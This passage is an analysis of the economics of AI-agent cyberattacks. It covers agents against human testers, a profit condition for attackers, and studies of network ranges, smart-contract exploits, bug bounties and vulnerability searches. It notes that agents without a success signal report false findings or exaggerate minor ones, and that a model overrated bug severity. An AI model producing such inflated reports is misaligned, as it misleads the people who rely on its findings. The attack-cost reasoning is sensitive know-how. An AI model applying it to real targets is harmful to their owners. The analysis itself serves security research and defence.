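Whether A2 costs less than a human depends on which of these baselines is used. One of the best testers, already employed at the median wage, costs $48 per finding, or 0.7 times as much as A2. An average tester hired for the study's fee costs $290 per finding, or 4.4 times as much as A2. The ratio changes sixfold even though the findings and the agent's bill are the same. For A1, the cheaper version, the ratio rises from about 1.6 to 9.5, so it costs less than the human under both baselines.

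The $48 figure is probably a little low, because one of the two most productive professionals did a lot of reconnaissance before the recorded session and the best testers are likely to earn more than the median.

The cost per valid finding also leaves out the work of rejecting invalid ones. About 97% of the humans' submissions were valid. If checking each submission takes half an hour, and both the checker and the average professional earn the median wage, the cost per valid finding becomes about $87 for A1, $104 for A2 and $122 for the professional. A1's cost advantage over the professional shrinks from threefold to 1.4-fold. These figures still exclude the cost of the person who watched the agents throughout, ready to stop them.

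The agents and humans also found different vulnerabilities. Four in five professionals found a way to take control of a Windows machine through a remote-access web page, but ARTEMIS missed it because it couldn't use a graphical interface well. ARTEMIS did break into an old server that the humans abandoned when their browsers couldn't load the page. An organisation that wants both vulnerabilities fixed would have to pay for the agent and a human tester, so it can't treat the agent as a cheaper replacement.

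Cybench scores would not have predicted the agents' ranking on the university network. ARTEMIS with GPT-5 solved 48.6% of Cybench challenges. CyAgent, a simpler harness, solved 45.9% with the same model, and Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to chance. On the network, again with GPT-5, ARTEMIS scored higher than half of the professionals, while CyAgent scored lower than all of them.

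## From a solved challenge to the cost of an attack

A flag is worth nothing outside a contest, so solving a challenge cheaply helps an attacker only if it leads to a profitable attack. Real attacks have costs beyond model inference, and they can fail for reasons that don't arise in an exercise.

### When an attack pays

An attacker makes a profit on average if

p × G > I + H + D + F / N

Here p is the chance that one attempt on a real target succeeds, and G is what the attacker gains from a success. I is the inference cost of an attempt, H is the cost of human labour, and D is the expected cost of being detected. F is the cost of preparation, which the attacker pays once and spreads over N attempts.

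The chance p is usually lower than the solve rate on an exercise, because every exercise contains a flaw that an agent can reach, while a real target may have none. The gain depends on what the attacker can steal, sell or extort. D is the chance of detection multiplied by the resulting loss, which can range from an abandoned server to a prison sentence. Running the model locally prevents a provider from detecting the attack, but the target still can. Wiz Research and Irregular say their published costs leave out building the agent, fitting it to a target and paying a person to work with it.

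Dividing both sides by p gives the gain that a success has to bring:

G > (I + H + D + F / N) / p

The term I / p is the expected cost per success. The other costs are also divided by p because the attacker pays them for failed attempts too. The table shows an invented attacker whose attempts succeed 5% of the time.

| Cost | Per attempt | Per success |
|---|---|---|
| Inference | $1 | $20 |
| Labour (five minutes at $12 an hour) | $1 | $20 |
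| Detection (1% chance of losing $200) | $2 | $40 |
| Preparation ($5,000 over 1,000 attempts) | $5 | $100 |
| Total | $9 | $180 |

If tokens became ten times cheaper, this attacker's cost per success would fall only from $180 to $162. If the chance of success fell to 1% instead, the cost per success would rise to $900.

### Many targets or one careful attempt

Irregular proposed its measure with attackers in mind who have limited money, attack many systems and need only some of the attacks to work. These groups can usually retry, because a failed attempt often leaves the target unchanged and is hard to trace. Defenders also have trouble telling real threats from failed attempts and ordinary traffic. Money is therefore the main limit, and Irregular considers even $1,000 per operation affordable for them.

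Irregular argues that for a skilled group trying to get into one guarded system, often on behalf of a state, a high chance of success in very few attempts can matter more than cost. A failed attempt can cause legal or political trouble, warn the defenders or close the route for good.

Suppose agent A costs $1 per attempt and succeeds 2% of the time, while agent B costs $100 and succeeds 80% of the time. Each success costs an average of $50 with A and $125 with B, so an attacker with $10,000 and plenty of targets gets about 200 successes from A and 80 from B. Now suppose there is only one target, a success is worth $1 million and a failure costs $500,000. One attempt with A loses about $470,000 on average, and one with B gains about $700,000. An attempt is profitable on average only if the agent succeeds more than about a third of the time, and the $99 difference in price hardly changes that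 threshold.

Many attackers can retry, but not forever. On Irregular's cryptography challenge, 1.7% of runs succeeded. Suppose an attack had the same success rate and cost per run, and the defender had a 10% chance of blocking further attempts after each failed run. The attacker would average about nine runs per target and break into only 15% of targets. The expected cost per success would still be $224, because the cost and success rate of each run wouldn't change. An attacker with hundreds of similar targets could move on to the next one, but one who needed a particular target would probably fail.

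An attacker can also hide an agent's failures if the target runs software that anyone can obtain. The agent can fail hundreds of times on a private copy, and the attacker then uses only the finished exploit on the target. Cost per success then measures the cost of developing the exploit, and the exploit itself must be reliable. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, note that an attacker may get only one chance to use an exploit, so buyers and sellers of exploits care about stability. For one browser-engine flaw they describe, the publicly known exploits worked only some of the time, but Claude Mythos Preview wrote one that worked almost every time.

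### Choosing where to look

In most exercises, the agent knows which system contains the flaw. When Wiz Research and Irregular had agents search the whole domain that hosted their ten challenges, the agents found several flags per run, but not all nine they had found before. Each flag cost 2 to 2.5 times as much, though still between $1 and $10.

The agents jumped between sites, tested superficial problems and seldom followed up a promising lead, while the human tester concentrated on interesting signs as they appeared. One of the harder challenges for the agents was finding a folder left open to the internet, which an experienced tester would have found quickly. The agents guessed folder names from lists they had written themselves, and failed whenever the right name wasn't on the list.

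The factor of 2 to 2.5 probably understates the cost of searching on the open internet, because this domain was full of planted flaws. Suppose an agent succeeds in half of its $1 runs against sites with a flaw, so each success costs $2 on average. If only one site in 50 has such a flaw and the attacker can't tell which, the average cost rises to $100.

Wiz Research and Irregular also tried an agent on a real incident. Software had flagged a Wiz customer's server, and the investigators wanted to know how the attacker had got in. They gave the agent three folders that an initial scan had found. It made about 500 tool calls in an hour, looking for a sophisticated flaw in those folders, and found nothing. A human investigator then took about five minutes to run a much larger scan and find an administration page that still had its default password.

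Five minutes at the median wage for a security analyst costs about $5. The comparison is a little unfair, since the investigator had watched the agent fail and started afresh, whereas the agent had started from partial results. This is also only one case, but it shows a kind of failure that retries may not fix, because even a hundred runs will fail if the agent always starts with the same three folders and never looks beyond them.

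Real targets can also be easier than exercises. In tests described in RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, one model saved time and money by building on the progress a different model had already made on a system. A benchmark could therefore overstate the cost of attacking a company that has only partly cleaned up after an earlier attack.

### When no flag confirms success

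An agent can use a flag to check whether it has succeeded or should keep going. Wiz Research and Irregular observed that without such a signal, agents report more false findings, exaggerate minor ones and have trouble recognising which access matters.

Someone then has to check the agent's claims, which can cost far more than the tokens. If each claimed break-in costs $2 in tokens and one claim in ten is true, a real break-in costs $20 in tokens. Checking all ten claims, at half an hour each and the median wage, adds about $310.

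Some real tasks have an equivalent of a flag. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, looked mostly for memory errors, partly because a standard tool can confirm them automatically. When they tested the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 on Firefox in this way, all 112 bugs they reported were real. No such tool exists for logic errors, where a program runs normally but does something its designers didn't intend.

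Even a real bug can be much less serious than the model's rating suggests. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that Mythos Preview rated eight of 27 published vulnerabilities as critical, but independent scoring and the software's maintainers confirmed only one of those ratings. In one case, the attacker would already have needed a privileged internal credential. An attacker who relied on the model's ratings would waste time and money on flaws like this.

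Flags can also make agents look less useful than they are. Taking the flag from a badly secured part of the test system is cheating in an exercise, but in a real attack, any unplanned shortcut to the goal is as good as the intended route.

### Attacks on whole networks

AISI's simulated networks are closer to a complete attack than a single challenge is. One of them, "The Last Ones", is a company network that takes 32 steps to capture, from first exploring it to gaining full control. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. In AISI's later tests, a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three.

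Each attempt had a budget of 100 million tokens. In AISI's earlier tests with 50 million tokens, every run cost less than $60, so an attempt with twice the budget would cost up to about $120 at the same rate. Three successes in ten attempts would cost at most about $400 each, and six in ten at most about $200 each. The human's 20 hours would cost about $1,240 at the median wage. These are rough estimates, and Mythos Preview's cost could be several times higher if its tokens cost more than those of the models tested earlier.

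The low cost applies to a network without active defenders or the usual security software. AISI did not penalise actions that would have set off an alarm, and it gave the agent access to the network at the start. We can therefore learn little about D from the results, and the success rate is probably higher than p would be on a defended network. AISI says it can't be sure that Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems. RAND calls for tests with active defenders, and AISI plans to build some.

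The real systems in Irregular's *FrontierCyber* keep their normal protections. Irregular also suggests versions where the agent must reach its goal without triggering alerts or rate limits. If Irregular ran the same challenges with and without a defence, such tests could show how much that defence raises the cost per success.

### Smart contracts

Few studies measure both the cost of an attack and the attacker's gain. The clearest example concerns smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that hold and transfer money automatically. A flaw in one can let an attacker take the money directly, so researchers can measure the gain by running the attack on a simulated copy of the blockchain.

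In a study that Anthropic published in December 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues first tested ten models on 405 smart contracts that real attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. Together, the models exploited 207 of them, taking $550.1 million in simulated money. This doesn't show that the attacks would have been profitable, because the researchers had chosen contracts they knew were vulnerable.

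Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agents searched 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. Each contract had public source code and at least $1,000 available for trading. Both agents found two new vulnerabilities, worth $3,694 in total. The table gives the results for GPT-5, which was cheaper to run.

| Quantity | Amount |
|---|---|
| Cost per contract scanned | $1.22 |
| Cost of scanning all 2,849 | $3,476 |
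| Cost per vulnerable contract found | $1,738 |
| Average revenue per exploit | $1,847 |
| Average profit per exploit | $109 |

About 0.07% of scans led to a profitable exploit, so nearly all of the money went to scanning contracts where GPT-5 found none. The total profit was $218 after subtracting only the cost of inference, and three and a half hours of human work at the median wage would have used it up.

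The estimate is also very uncertain because it is based on only two successes. The 95% interval for the cost per vulnerable contract runs from about $480 to $14,400. One flaw was worth about $2,500, so the scan would have lost money if GPT-5 had missed either flaw.

The gains also depended on timing and competition. The larger flaw could have brought in almost $19,000 in June, when the market held more money. Someone else recovered the money at risk and returned it to its owners. The simulation also gave the agent a million units of the blockchain's currency, while a real attacker would have to own or borrow whatever an exploit required.

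A real attacker could also do better by choosing contracts more carefully, since Xiao and colleagues used only simple filters. If an attacker could rule out half of the contracts without losing either vulnerable one, the cost per find would drop to $869 and the average profit would rise to $978.

Newer models also need fewer tokens for a successful exploit. The median fell by 70.2% over four generations of Claude models, though a chart in the same study shows an overall fall of 65.8%. Xiao and colleagues conclude from this that an attacker gets about 3.4 times as many exploits for the same money. That follows only if unsuccessful scans become cheaper at the same rate, since they made up almost all of the cost.

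The cost of an exploit is also a poor guide to its value. In the group's data on 48 contracts attacked in 2025, the amount stolen depended mainly on how much money the contract held and had almost no correlation with the complexity of the code. Two contracts accounted for 92% of the simulated revenue from flaws exploited after the models' training data ended. On one of them, a solve rate would give GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 one success each, although GPT-5 took $1.12 million and Opus took $3.5 million. Opus took more because it went on to attack other places with the same flaw.

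In May 2026, Cheng and colleagues reported tests on 12 contracts that real attackers had exploited that year, with eight attempts per contract for each model. Mythos Preview exploited all 12 and could take $35 million from them. The result shows a large rise in what models can steal from contracts with a known problem. But the costs were not reported, and, again, an attacker would first have had to find these contracts.

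### Bug bounties as a measure of gain

*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) used bounties to assign dollar values to agents' results. It recreated 25 real software systems with 40 flaws for which organisations had paid bounties of $10 to $30,485. In the "Detect" task, the agent had to find a flaw without hints and write an attack that worked on the vulnerable version but not on a repaired one. In the "Exploit" task, it received a description of the flaw and only had to write the attack. Each agent had up to three attempts per task.

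The table divides each agent's token cost by the number of tasks it solved. The calculation assumes the published costs are totals for all 40 tasks, because some are too high to be costs per task. For example, three runs at the agent's limits would cost about $12 at GPT-4.1's list prices, but the paper gives $44 for "Detect".

| Agent | Flaws found (of 40) | Cost per flaw found | Average bounty | Cost per exploit of a described flaw |
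|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with o3 | 5 | $24.60 | $744 | $1.79 |
| Codex with o4-mini | 2 | $35.00 | $1,200 | $1.15 |
| Claude Code | 2 | $92.50 | $675 | $1.74 |
| Simple agent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2 | $101.50 | $513 | $2.33 |
| Simple agent, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | $66.00 | $1,080 | $0.63 |
| Simple agent, DeepSeek-R1 | 1 | $115.00 | $125 | $1.33 |
| Simple agent, GPT-4.1 | 0 | none ($44 spent) | – | $0.23 |
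| Simple agent, o3 | 0 | none ($368 spent) | – | $13.07 |

For the agents that found any flaws, finding and exploiting a flaw cost 14 to 106 times as much as exploiting one from a description. The gap in the Wiz tests was much smaller, a factor of 2 to 2.5. The agents found so few flaws that the exact ratios mean little, but it is clear that an exercise that reveals the flaw leaves out most of the cost of finding one.

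When Zhang and colleagues also told the agents the general category of the flaw, the total bounties the agents earned rose from $9,700 to $18,705. Since there are fewer than 1,000 categories, the paper compares the hint to spending more computing power on a problem. But an attacker who didn't know the category would have to try many, and trying every one could multiply the bill several hundredfold while only about doubling the bounties.

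The eight agents together spent $1,174 on "Detect", about an eighth of what they earned in bounties. That doesn't mean attacks on these systems would be profitable, because every system contained a flaw that someone had already found, and a bounty is what a company pays for a report, not what a criminal would earn. Zhang and colleagues did not estimate the damage an attacker could do in dollars, because it is harder to measure.

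### The cost of searching for new flaws

Carlini and colleagues used Mythos Preview to look for unknown flaws in widely used software. It found a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine remotely. The run that found the bug cost less than $50, but the group made about 1,000 runs for just under $20,000 in total and could not have known in advance which one would succeed.

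For an attacker who wanted a bug this serious, the relevant cost is therefore $20,000. The search also produced several dozen other findings, many of them presumably minor. If there were about 40, the average cost was around $500 per finding. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg, a program that handles video for many online services, cost about $10,000 and found several important vulnerabilities.

These sums are part of F, the preparation cost in the condition for profit. An attacker can use one unknown flaw against every machine that has it. Spread over 1,000 targets, $20,000 adds $20 to the cost of each attempt, but an attacker with a single target has to recover the whole amount from it. The number of vulnerable machines falls after the maintainers publish a fix.

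Finding a flaw may not be enough for an attack. According to *FrontierCyber*, the faulty code may not run on the target, the attacker may have no way to reach it, or the flaw may not lead to anything useful. The FFmpeg flaw that Carlini and colleagues describe in detail can crash the program, but they think it would be hard to turn into a working exploit. Mythos Preview found many flaws in the Linux kernel that an attacker could trigger remotely, but even after several thousand scans, the kernel's layered defences kept it from exploiting any of them remotely. If each scan cost about as much as an OpenBSD run, the scans cost tens of thousands of dollars in total without producing a remote exploit.

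It did write exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of a Linux machine. According to Help Net Security, one of these started from a flaw that was already public, took less than a day and cost less than $2,000 in inference. An attacker would first need an account on the machine. None of these searches came with an estimate of what the flaws would be worth to a criminal, so they give only the cost side of the condition.

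### Does one cheap step make the whole attack cheap?

An attack usually consists of several stages, such as choosing a target, getting in, moving through the network and turning the access into money. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework for evaluating AI in cyberattacks covers this whole chain to identify where AI lowers the cost. A model that is very good at one stage may not lower the total cost.

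Suppose a human team spends $1,000 on studying the target, $2,000 on getting in, $1,500 on spreading through the network and $500 on collecting the money. If an agent gets in for $20, that stage becomes 100 times cheaper, but the total falls only from $5,000 to $3,020. In general, if a stage makes up a share s of the cost and becomes k times cheaper, the new total is

1 − s + s / k

of the old one. Here, even a free break-in would leave 60% of the cost. If getting in had made up 95% of the cost, the same hundredfold saving would make the whole attack about 17 times cheaper.

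Making one step cheap therefore makes the whole chain cheap only if that step accounted for most of the cost. The effect can be greater for people who couldn't do the step themselves. Carlini and colleagues report that engineers at Anthropic with no security training asked Mythos Preview to find a way to take over a machine remotely, and had a working exploit the next morning. Previously, such people would have had to pay an expert, if they could find one willing to help.

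AI may also lower the cost of getting past some defences. Some protections make an attack tedious without stopping it, and Carlini and colleagues expect these to lose much of their value because a model can get through tedious steps quickly. They expect those that form a hard barrier to remain important.

A chain also has to succeed at every stage. If an agent had a 90% chance of completing each of 32 steps and couldn't retry any, it would finish the sequence only 3.4% of the time. To finish 30% of the time, as Mythos Preview first did on AISI's network, it would need about a 96% chance at each step. Agents can retry in practice, but on a monitored network each retry gives the defenders another chance to notice. A complete attack can therefore be expensive even if each step costs little.

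Smart contracts are an exception because attacking one takes few steps. The exploit itself transfers the money, and the attacker needs no access to anyone's network. Profits are therefore easy to measure on smart contracts, but they don't reliably indicate what an attacker would make from a hospital or a bank.

### Defenders can buy the same searches

Anyone can pay for these searches, including the people who maintain the software. Carlini and colleagues think attackers could have the advantage in the short term, but they expect AI to help defenders more than attackers in the long run. They compare it with fuzzers, programs that feed software random input until it crashes. Fuzzers are now a standard tool for making software safer, though some people feared they would mainly help attackers.

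Attackers and defenders face the same price only for the search. An attacker can stop after finding one usable flaw, but a defender has to check the findings, repair the real flaws and get the repairs onto users' machines. Writing a repair can be cheap: in *BountyBench*, Codex with o4-mini repaired 36 of the 40 flaws described to it for $21 in total, or 58 cents per repair. But Zhang and colleagues caution that such repairs may be incomplete or may break something that the benchmark's tests don't cover.

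Checking has been a larger obstacle. Help Net Security reports that Mythos Preview produced 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in 281 open-source projects. By 22 May 2026, outside security firms had reviewed 1,900 and confirmed 1,726 of them, but maintainers had fixed only 97. Even at half an hour each, reviewing the remaining 21,119 would take one person about five years and cost roughly $656,000 at the median wage. A smaller share of these might be confirmed, because the ones already reviewed were probably not a random sample.

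Many security teams also seem to detect more vulnerabilities than they can repair. In July 2026, the security company Echo surveyed more than 80 senior security leaders in the United States. 37% of them called this the biggest barrier to a safer software supply chain, and only 11% planned to invest next in more detection.

A fix also protects only the users who install it. Until they do, a published fix can help attackers by showing where the flaw is. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known Linux flaws. It chose 40 that looked exploitable and wrote working exploits for more than half of them.

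Defenders have one clear price advantage. The developer of a smart contract needs to scan only that contract, for about $1.22, while scanning all 2,849 contracts with GPT-5 cost $1,738 per vulnerable contract found. But someone has to run the scan and act on the result. When Xiao and colleagues tried to warn the developers of the two vulnerable contracts, one didn't reply and the other had left no contact details. Four days after the agent found the flaw in the second contract, a real attacker used it to take about $1,000.
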